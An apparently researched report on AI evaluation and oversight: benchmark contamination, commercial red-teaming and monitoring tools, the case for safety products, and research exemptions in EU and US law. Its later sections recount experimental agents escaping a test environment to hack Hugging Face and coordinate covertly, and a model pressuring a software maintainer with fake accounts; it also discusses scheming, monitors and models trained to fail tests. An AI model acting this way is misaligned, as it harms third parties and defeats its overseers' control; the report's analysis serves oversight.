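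| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The 10-point gap in the last row is in the direction a leak would produce, but at this accuracy a gap must be about 15 points to be statistically significant. Epoch found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was significant.

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI correctly described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". But if the two groups of problems were equally hard for the model, a gap at least this unusual would have about a 3% probability under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The held-out problems may be easier, in which case the comparison could hide a leak, because any gain from memorised answers would have to exceed the difference in difficulty before it showed.

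Epoch could check this by testing other companies' models, which have had no access to the solutions, on both groups of problems. If those models show the same gap, a difference in difficulty explains it. If only OpenAI's models do unusually well on the exposed problems, a leak becomes more likely.

Held-out problems also become less secret with use. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the text of the held-out Tier 4 problems went to OpenAI's servers, though the solutions did not.

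No held-out set can detect the indirect uses that worried the commenter. If a developer uses the exposed problems to choose a better training method, or trains on new problems of the same kind, the model improves on both the exposed and held-out problems, so no gap appears. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, for example, uses tasks that mirror the formats of two well-known coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The tasks were not chosen to raise a score, and a check against six benchmarks found no overlap. Such training can produce real skill, and it is compatible with a promise not to train on particular questions. But it can also make a model's scores on a familiar format overstate its ability at unfamiliar work.

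A held-out set makes memorisation and narrow practice easier to detect. In *LegoEnv*, a model's success rate on test tasks rose from 37.6% to around 38–41% and then levelled off, while its reward on the training tasks kept rising. Anyone who looked only at the training reward would have thought the model was still improving.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the benchmark is "impossible to check from outside". The scores of the models Epoch tested make massive memorisation unlikely, but they cannot rule out a modest leak.

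### Later FrontierMath benchmarks

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors, leaving 338. The old errors could help detect leaks, because a model that repeats a strange wrong answer from the original answer key has probably seen the key.

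The dispute now matters less for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. Training such a model on these problems would teach it very little, since nearly all its attempts would already succeed.

Epoch has since tried arrangements that depend less on secrecy. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved research questions, so there are no answers to leak. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch promises to grant access uniformly and never exclusively, and buyers must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem about any success. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns this benchmark, and OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026.

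This is clearly better for contributors, who can read the terms before they take part. But a verifier can supply a reward as well as a score, so Epoch is openly selling something that could help train models. It would be of limited use for training at first, because a model that fails every attempt gets no signal, though a developer could still use it to search many attempts for one that works.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced the newest benchmark, a public set of 68 problems that were open as of August 2026, along with the code for running the test. It doesn't need secret questions or a paid verifier. Solutions will eventually enter training data, but Epoch can exclude problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This works only while enough problems remain unsolved. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems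 and the other four models solved none.

### Safety tests as training material

A developer could also train a model on a safety evaluation, and the effect would depend on what the training rewards. If a test measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, rewarding success makes the model more dangerous. Rewarding failure could teach the model to fail on anything that resembles the test while keeping the underlying skill, so the developer would see a reassuring score for a model that is still dangerous.

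Some safety data, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, are already used for both training and testing. A developer that used them for both on the same model would partly be testing it on examples it had already seen. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is worthwhile, but its score on those same requests is then weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

Public evidence of reuse is weaker for dangerous-capability tests. *LegoEnv* and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* concern tool use and health advice. They show that reuse is technically easy, but not whether any developer has trained on a test of, say, bioweapons knowledge. The FrontierMath agreement offers little guidance for a written rule because it was verbal and covered only training. The overlap check in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* is more specific, because it names the benchmarks that the researchers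 compared with their training tasks, but it describes only one training run and does not commit anyone to anything in future.

Some safety advocates want more of this reuse. BlueDot Impact urges people to build evaluations of beneficial skills, such as interpretability research, vaccine development and network defence, and to sell them to AI companies as training environments. It suggests a company might pay for about 100 problems after a successful trial, and two people could produce a first batch in a month. Nobody breaks a promise if the makers and contributors know from the start that the problems are for training.

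It is hard to choose skills that help safety more than they help everything else. BlueDot Impact itself warns against general capabilities "dressed up in safety language", and network defence is a borderline case, since a model that learns to recognise intrusions also learns much about how to carry them out. Training can also weaken skills that the scoring leaves out. Every training request in *LegoEnv* called for the model to change something, so the model was never rewarded for declining. After supervised training on these tasks, two weaker models scored five to eight points lower on a test of whether they recognise when none of their tools fits a request.

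## Testing and monitoring tools sold as products

A fixed benchmark becomes less useful once models have trained on it, but a tool that generates new tests or monitors an AI system in use can stay useful for years. Companies that deploy AI will pay for such tools, and the makers have reached these customers in different ways. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a red-teaming tool. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded the security company Gray Swan. Apollo Research, which already studied dangerous behaviour in AI models, built a monitoring tool called Watcher.

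### How Promptfoo began

The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* recounts that Ian Webster wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading a team at the chat service Discord. The team built products on language models, and he found that existing security scanners could not test for the ways these products fail. In 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo founded a company, which later raised about $23.4 million.

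Promptfoo automates red-teaming. A developer describes what an application is for, and the tool writes requests meant to make the application misbehave, sends them, and has an AI model grade the answers. When a request succeeds, the tool analyses why and tries variations.

Promptfoo's purpose makes it a borderline safety research artifact. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they wanted to make testing easy for developers and soon saw that security and safety risks were the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products. They published the code under the MIT licence, so contributors could not object to a sale in itself. But according to The Next Web, developers, including teams at Anthropic and Google, had adopted the tool on the premise that it belonged to its community and not to any one vendor.

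### The promise to stay open source

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. OpenAI said it would continue developing the open-source project, and The Next Web reported that it had pledged to keep the current licence. Webster and D'Angelo added that the tool would still support models from many providers.

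OpenAI has kept these promises so far. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) found on 9 November that Promptfoo still had an MIT licence and had issued a release two weeks earlier. Cankurt's *Promptfoo* lists support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 among the tool's updates and counts 394 contributors, up from about 248 at the time of the sale. The free version allows only 10,000 probes (requests to the system under test) a month, but it had this limit before the deal.

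The MIT licence makes the promise to keep Promptfoo open source unusually easy to check and fairly hard to undo. If OpenAI closed future versions, others could continue developing the last open one. OpenAI also has a selfish reason to maintain the project, since in June it began winding down its own testing product, Evals, and advised customers to move to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026).

A gradual change is more likely than a sudden one. OpenAI now sells a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming, to large customers, and it could put the best new features there while leaving the free tool technically open. Neither promise specified how long it would last or which features would stay free. Cankurt still described the project's future as unclear in November.

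### What Promptfoo's users lost

The licence covers the code, but part of Promptfoo runs on the company's servers. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains what happens during red-teaming if the user has not connected an OpenAI account:

| Step | Where it runs | What Promptfoo's servers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Running the application under test | User's computer | Nothing, unless a hosted step needs the answers |
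| Writing the tests | Promptfoo's servers | The application's purpose, the test settings and the user's email address |
| Grading the results | Promptfoo's servers | Each test request, the application's answer and the grading criteria |

Until March, these data went to Promptfoo when it was a small company that sold no models of its own. Promptfoo is now an OpenAI subsidiary, so an OpenAI competitor that keeps the default settings gives it a record of the requests that made the competitor's product fail. Connecting an OpenAI account doesn't prevent this, because the work then goes through OpenAI directly. Users can choose another provider, such as Anthropic, for much of the work, but tests for harmful content, bias, and medical or financial advice use Promptfoo's servers unless the customer pays for an on-premise version.

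There is no evidence that OpenAI has used such data against a competitor, but outsiders could not tell if it had. Large rivals will know which settings to change, but small ones may not, especially since the project's front page says that Promptfoo evaluations run entirely on the user's machine. That is true of ordinary evaluations but not, by default, of red-teaming.

OpenAI also now owns a tool that many developers use to compare its models with competitors' models. Anyone can inspect the tool's public code for bias, but not the graders that run on the servers. Professional evaluators have not settled how to treat this kind of ownership. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has a standard on independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor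 but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

Independent suppliers are becoming harder to find. AI Founders' *Your Agent-Ops Vendor Is Now Someone Else's Feature* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Meta and OpenAI each bought a tool for testing, watching or running AI agents in the first week of November. Users of one tool had 16 days' notice before its cloud service closed. Promptfoo's users are better protected because they can keep running the code whatever OpenAI does with the servers.

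### Gray Swan

Gray Swan's founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, had spent over a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. According to AI Summit NY's *Gray Swan AI*, they published research on attacks against language models, then red-teamed models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, which led them to build the Arena, a standing competition to break AI models. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* reports over 23,000 participants.

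Gray Swan's two main products are Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's AI system before release, and Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while the system is running. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, says that the Arena has produced more than a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train the models behind both products.

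The papers by Gray Swan's founders remain available to everyone. The company sells the founders' expertise and data it collected later, so it withdrew nothing from research to make these products. Its independence is a more serious concern. Link reports that 11 recent system cards (the safety reports developers publish with new models), including some from OpenAI, cite Gray Swan's work. Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, so he helps oversee the safety of models his company tests. The arrangement gives OpenAI real expertise, but a reader who wants an outsider's opinion of its models should know about both roles.

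### Tools that help both sides

Gray Swan can train an attacking product and a defending one on the same data because both need to know which attacks work. Defenders have to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one, but defenders can test and repair a system before release. If they don't test it, someone else may find the flaws first.

OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks the company's other models to make them more resistant to prompt injection, in which malicious instructions reach a model through material it reads (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*). OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house because it works too well to release, but anybody can download Promptfoo, another of its tools. Treating the two differently is reasonable if Promptfoo adds little to what attackers can already do, which is also the baseline Anthropic chose for its scale of jailbreak severity.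 It will become less reasonable if Promptfoo catches up with GPT-Red.

OpenAI relies on terms of use for its managed service. Its *Red teaming* tells customers to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express permission to test. This gives the company grounds to cut off a customer, but the open-source tool's MIT licence has no such rule, so it does not restrict what a stranger can test. Monitors have a similar problem, since someone with a private copy could practise avoiding detection. If the maker hosts the monitor, it can at least notice repeated attempts.

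### Watcher

Apollo is best known for research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo published its product vision in January 2026 and introduced Watcher with the networking company Tailscale in February.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) compares Watcher, its tool for monitoring coding agents, to the software companies use to manage employees' laptops and detect intrusions on them. Security teams set firm limits on what the agents may do, and engineers configure the rest. Watcher Live checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them or steer the agent back to its task. Watcher Analyze lets a company search current and past sessions for failures, from leaked passwords to attempts to escape oversight. Customers are likely to see far more leaked passwords than attempts to escape oversight.

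Apollo's monitoring team has a research group that develops monitors and a product group that turns them into something companies can deploy. Experience with customers then informs the research. Apollo says it will publish its findings so that AI developers can improve their own monitors.

Some of those developers are both partners and, in effect, competitors of Apollo Research. In two pilots in 2026, Apollo attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to approve or block their coding agents' actions. Watcher Live does the same job. An organisation that sells a monitor could gain from finding weaknesses in someone else's, or from using what it learned there. But people who build monitors are also among the best placed to find these weaknesses.

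### Inspect and Docent

Similar tools can be maintained without being sold. The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a widely used framework for running evaluations, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce maintains Docent, which helps researchers analyse records of what AI agents did. Agent Security Index reports that Inspect has an MIT licence and had a new release on 7 November 2026, so the publicly funded tool is still being updated. Promptfoo has about eight times as many stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, but it is aimed at application developers, a much larger group.

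Neither Inspect nor Docent has to earn money from AI companies, and Inspect's developer is part of the UK government, so a competitor can't buy it. But public bodies and non-profits can lose their funding if a minister cuts a budget or a donor loses interest, and they depend on developers for access to the newest models. Transluce, which makes Docent, is one of four groups, along with Apollo, Goodfire and METR, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a programme that lets outsiders assess OpenAI's systems from inside the company. Bak-Coleman warns that the hope of future access can shape what an evaluator says now, which is a risk even for evaluators that don't sell anything.

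### The argument for safety products

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that some tools can be profitable and also make much more powerful AI systems safer. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that could competently run research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. The longer version of the piece has four main premises, and Hobbhahn thinks the case fails if market incentives and safety conflict.

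His first premise is that the protections buyers need overlap with those needed against extreme risks. A business wants to stop an agent from leaking its data, while an AI developer may worry that a model is scheming inside the company. A good method for detecting one kind of failure can often be adapted to detect the other, and access controls that stop a dishonest employee also limit a misaligned model. Because ordinary failures are common, a team working on them also gets feedback quickly.

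But customers pay for tools that address the failures they see, which may pull a company away from working on rare, severe ones. Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways." In one example, a company starts by selling safety evaluations to AI developers and then finds that capability tests and training environments earn more. BlueDot Impact's advice to sell evaluations as training environments would take a company into that business, although BlueDot wants the environments to teach beneficial skills. In another example, AI developers are too small a market, so the company ends up building whatever large businesses want.

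Hobbhahn replies that founders who care about extreme risks are more likely to resist drift, and that theoretical research and most governance work should stay outside companies. He also admits that he worries about his own motivated reasoning, since people can almost always argue that the more profitable choice will help safety in the long run. This weakens his reply, because it relies on founders' good intentions, and well-meaning founders can talk themselves into drifting.

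The second premise is that today's methods will carry over to stronger systems. Hobbhahn expects the first AGI to be a scaled-up version of current models. If so, tools for running evaluations should need little change, and agents will probably still act through code and English even if their reasoning becomes unreadable. He concedes that anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on new theory should reject the argument.

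Apollo's own research gives reasons for doubt. In its May update, Apollo reported that models appear better behaved when they reason about oversight, and predicted that misalignment would become harder to detect as models grow more aware of their situation. In September, Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading. A monitor that blocks an agent from sending a password to a stranger should still work fairly well, because it checks the agent's action, not its motive. A monitor meant to detect scheming may not, and that failure would matter most to Hobbhahn's case.

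The third premise is about funding. Hobbhahn expects safety research to become increasingly automated and estimates that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for this work in 2026 or 2027. He thinks investors usually provide such sums faster than donors. BlueDot Impact gives the example of Flapping Airplanes, an AI start-up whose investors put in $180 million at once, about as much as some of the biggest donors to AI safety give away in a year.

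Investors want a return, however, and may prefer that it come from work other than safety research. When Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026, the first use it announced for the money was expanding sales and marketing, followed by closer partnerships with AI developers and a larger team. That is normal for a growing company, but it makes the amount a safety company raises a poor measure of how much it spends on safety. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post suggested that founders should first build whatever sells and return to safety later with more capital. This might work for a few, but founders who follow this advice would be planning the very drift away from safety that Hobbhahn fears.

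Finally, Hobbhahn argues that purely commercial rivals would do the work later and worse. They would wait for demand, but catastrophic risks have to be prevented before anyone has experienced them. They would also lack people who understand those risks. The obvious objection is that someone will build profitable safety tools anyway, so people who care about safety should work on problems the market ignores.

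The market has grown quickly since then, which supports the objection in the case of ordinary security. Promptfoo had reached 350,000 developers by the time of its sale, and larger firms were soon buying its competitors. Hobbhahn still has a point about extreme risks. Agent Security Index advises buyers to check five features of a red-teaming tool, such as whether it can hold long conversations and run before every release, but none of the five concerns a model that deceives its overseers.

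### Whether monitors speed up AI development

A commenter who was considering building safety monitors raised a different objection, that such a monitor might in practice be a product that makes AI reliable enough for commercial use. If businesses would otherwise have held back, the monitor would make AI more profitable and so encourage developers to build stronger models. This financial incentive would be a capability externality even if the monitor did not directly improve the models.

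Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors could make commercial AI more capable, and that safety was partly holding it back. But he thought monitors were unlikely to advance the frontier, since AI companies already employ hundreds of people full-time to do that, and he saw little harm in other programmers working faster. The commenter replied that most of those employees were not building monitors, and repeated the point about profits.

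Hobbhahn's reply addresses concerns about capability better than concerns about money. Promptfoo's founders also said that safety risks kept large companies from releasing AI products, so these tools sell partly because they remove a reason to delay release. Any single tool probably has a small effect. Anthropic and OpenAI already monitor their own coding agents, and businesses would very likely still be using agents without Watcher. But by the same reasoning, Watcher also contributes less to the safety of those agents, unless it catches problems that the developers' monitors miss.

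Another commenter saw the link with profit as an advantage because safety work that makes AI more valuable attracts money and talent. Anthropic took a similar view in its 2023 essay. But a monitor could make businesses confident enough to deploy agents widely while missing the rare failures that would do the most damage.

### What these groups publish now

Apollo's publications so far mostly don't show commercial work pulling it away from severe risks. In its May update, Apollo moved its scheming research away from testing current models and towards studying whether future ones will develop misaligned goals. It gave the scientific reason that tests of today's models cannot predict the next generation. The new work is also further from anything a customer would buy.

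Apollo's monitoring research is closer to the product. Between May and October 2026, Apollo published a research agenda, a comparison of 16 language models as monitors, advice on writing instructions for monitors, and accounts of its two pilots. Competitors can use the comparison and the advice, so a company that cared only about sales might have kept them to itself. Apollo also promised reports on risks seen across large numbers of real deployments, but its monitoring page listed none by mid-October. Such reports would be among the best public benefits of selling a monitor, but they are also the hardest to produce because the evidence may include a customer's private code.

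Gray Swan gives more reason for concern. Its founders became known for publishing attacks, and the company now advertises intelligence from the Arena that "simply doesn't exist anywhere else". BlueDot Impact defends this sort of secrecy by arguing that the research would otherwise not exist, provided that companies bring new people into the field and do not just hire them from non-profits. Gray Swan's founders were already publishing as academics, so it is doubtful that they meet this condition, although a university would have struggled to run a competition with 23,000 participants.

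Pressure from AI companies can also limit what evaluators publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over these publications because they worried about trade secrets. A non-profit that depends on the same companies for access faces that pressure too. Apollo's publications from its product period cover less than a year, which is a short record, and drift of the kind Hobbhahn describes would probably show first in the projects the group no longer started.

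## How a research label changes oversight

Gray Swan and Apollo sell their tools openly, so they have the ordinary duties of any supplier. A developer that describes a model as research may have fewer duties if a research exemption applies. These exemptions lift legal duties from systems or activities used for research, and the main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York all have at least one. They depend on what the developer does with the model and who else can use it, so calling the model "research" in an announcement isn't enough to qualify.

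### The EU's two exclusions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) covers AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8), as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. The second exclusion doesn't require a scientific motive, so it applies to a company developing a chatbot for sale as well as to a university.

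The word "sole" makes the research exclusion in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act narrow, because a model loses the exclusion if its owner also uses it for another purpose. Recital 25, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that other AI systems remain covered even when people use them for research, so a commercial chatbot isn't exempt just because a biologist uses it in the laboratory.

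Both exclusions depend on terms that the Act defines, and Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) gives the definitions alongside the article. Placing on the market means the "first making available" of a system or model in the EU. Putting into service applies only to systems, and it includes supplying one "for own use", so a company can do it without any customers. The Act also covers providers who give their systems away.

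Most of the Act's rules for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic concern general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model can therefore become a general-purpose model in law on the day of its release, even if its weights haven't changed. The period before release can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it to the public.

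The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer that tries out an unfinished hiring system on real applicants has to follow the Act, even if it calls the trial an experiment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, left both exclusions and the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It also let developers test more kinds of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, subject to safeguards.

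The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and here the legislators did consider safety research. According to a recital, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies. That protection depends on a defence under national law, so a red-teamer could be protected in one member state but not in another.

### "Deploy" in California and New York

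California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. So if a developer fine-tunes its frontier model for red-teaming, the new version is also a frontier model, even if the fine-tuning used little compute.

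The law has no general exemption for research, but its definition of "deploy" contains an exception. Deploying a model means letting a third party use, alter or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the access is for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. The exception matters because a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved.

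Other duties begin before anyone outside the company has access to a model. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models it uses only internally. It must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

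Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, but it also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" is exempt. A laboratory therefore doesn't have to report deception that it set out to test for, but the exemption doesn't cover deception during a test of something else.

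New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed agreed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which take effect on 1 January 2027, include the same exception for evaluation. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

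Unlike California, New York explicitly exempts some researchers. Its act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, or to Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. Non-profit laboratories are not exempt, however independent they are. This makes little difference for now, because very few organisations other than large companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

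The EU's exclusion for scientific research requires a "sole purpose", while the exception in California and New York requires only a "primary purpose". If a company gives outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it, but they also get some useful work out of it, the company could still rely on the state exception but would lose the EU exclusion.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), needed no research exemption because it imposed no duties on developers. It told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests. The developer can then give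 the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The order rules out using this framework to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Under this framework, sharing a model early prompts government review, whereas in California sharing a model for evaluation postpones the transparency report. But outsiders can't tell how the framework works in practice. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Although the framework is voluntary, the government could still use other means of compulsion, and it used export controls to stop the release of Fable 5 ten days after the order.

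The order also directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. It contains no exception for research. The main federal hacking law would still require prosecutors to prove intent, which would be difficult if a company's agents had broken in against its wishes.

### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a large AI company retrains a frontier model to attack other models, purely for red-teaming research. Its researchers use the model for some months. The company then shares it with ten outside testers and later sells it. The company operates in California, New York and the EU, and all of this happens in 2027, when New York's law is in force.

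| Stage | EU | California | New York | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No duties under the Act | Safety framework, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus a disclosure statement on file | Company may ask whether the model is covered |
| Internal use | None while research is the only purpose | Summaries of any internal-use risk assessments | The same | Nothing further |
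| Ten outside testers | Probably none, unless they test in real-world conditions | No transparency report if evaluation is the main purpose | The same | Company may give the government access first |
| Sale | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Transparency report | The same | Nothing compulsory |

A company that wanted to keep a powerful model away from regulators would gain much more from the research label in the EU than in California. Almost all of the EU duties begin when the model is sold, including technical documentation, a public summary of the training data and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks. In California, most of the duties apply from the start, and selling the model adds one required document.

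The table simplifies internal use. If the company's security team in Paris starts using the model to test the company's own products, research is no longer the model's only purpose, and the company may have put a system into service "for own use". Its duties would then depend on the kind of system. A tool for attacking chatbots is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the company might lose the research exclusion and still have few new duties.

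The ten testers are the hardest case. If a bank spends two weeks looking for the model's weaknesses and reports them to the company, it is evaluating the model. If the bank's engineers then keep the model to test the bank's own chatbot, they are using it, and the company has probably deployed it under California law before selling it to anyone. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing mostly used Mythos Preview to repair their own software, so by the same reasoning, giving them access was very likely deployment.

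### What "research preview" tells users

None of these laws mentions research previews. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview in November 2022, before any of the laws existed. It used the label to tell users that it was still studying the system and wanted to learn from how people used it. This was true, and it gave users fair warning that the answers might be wrong. But users couldn't learn from the label what OpenAI was studying, when the study would end, or what result would make the company withdraw the chatbot.

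Users could infer from ChatGPT's price that it was an experiment. But by January 2025, OpenAI was presenting Operator, a web-browsing agent, as a research preview for subscribers who paid $200 a month. In 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "gated research preview" and published a price list for it. By then customers could learn little from the label about whether a system was a commercial product. It mostly meant that the system was unfinished and that the maker might change or withdraw it.

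A public research preview would get no exemption under today's rules. In the EU it would count as being on the market even if it were free, and in California it would count as available to third parties for use. Collecting feedback does not make evaluation the primary purpose, since by that standard almost every chatbot would be exempt. If OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview today, with a model large enough to be covered, it would have to publish the same transparency report as for any other release.

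The label could still matter in a dispute, because a company might argue that it had warned users to expect mistakes. A court might consider that warning when deciding whether the company's marketing was misleading. The defence would work better against a customer who relied on a wrong answer than against someone who had never used the system.

Calling a launch "research" also suggests care that the company may not have taken. University researchers who experiment on people usually need the participants' informed consent and an ethics board's approval. Under Recital 25 of the AI Act, research should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards. OpenAI's users agreed to terms of service, which is a much weaker form of consent.

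### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in what was meant to be an isolated environment. The models got out and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents attacked for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

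This was safety research in a fairly strict sense, since developers need to know how well a model can hack before they release it. No customer was using the models, so the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires at deployment was not yet due. As a large developer, OpenAI did have to follow its safety framework, which had to cover risks from internal use. But SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check that a test environment is isolated before a hacking test begins.

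The break-in may not have been a reportable incident under SB 53. It killed nobody, and the reported harm was far below $1 billion. The strongest argument for reporting it would be that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The law's exception for evaluations would not have helped OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking, not to make models escape. But the state would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

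OpenAI did allow an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They concentrated on one week in July and found that the agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. METR said OpenAI had not removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI was much more open than the law required, but the investigation began after the attack and depended on OpenAI's permission.

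State officials did not treat the research purpose as an excuse. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 states complained that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had been testing its models internally, so "released" is a questionable description of what it intended, though the distinction made little difference to Hugging Face.

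California opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a community. Both are general laws with no special allowance for AI research.

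The state argues that OpenAI ran dangerous tests and misled the public about its safety practices. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published since July.

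The possible penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be small:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

If the court instead counted every Californian who saw a misleading safety statement, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. An internal test earns nothing directly, so the state would probably have to connect these profits to products that OpenAI sold using its safety claims.

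No court has ruled on the claims yet, so it is too early to say that OpenAI is liable. But the research purpose has not kept the company from being sued. The research purpose probably did reduce scrutiny beforehand, mainly because the research was internal. A purely commercial internal test would have received about as little attention.

### The UK institute's test

The second incident, also in July 2026, happened at an evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

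Anthropic was already selling Mythos 5 to approved users, so the research label applied only to the test. SB 53 would have given the maintainer little protection. Giving a model to an evaluator is not deployment, and the institute has no duties as a developer because it did not train Mythos 5. Anthropic does have such duties, but it seems unlikely that it had to report the incident, since there was no catastrophe and the model had deceived a stranger rather than Anthropic.

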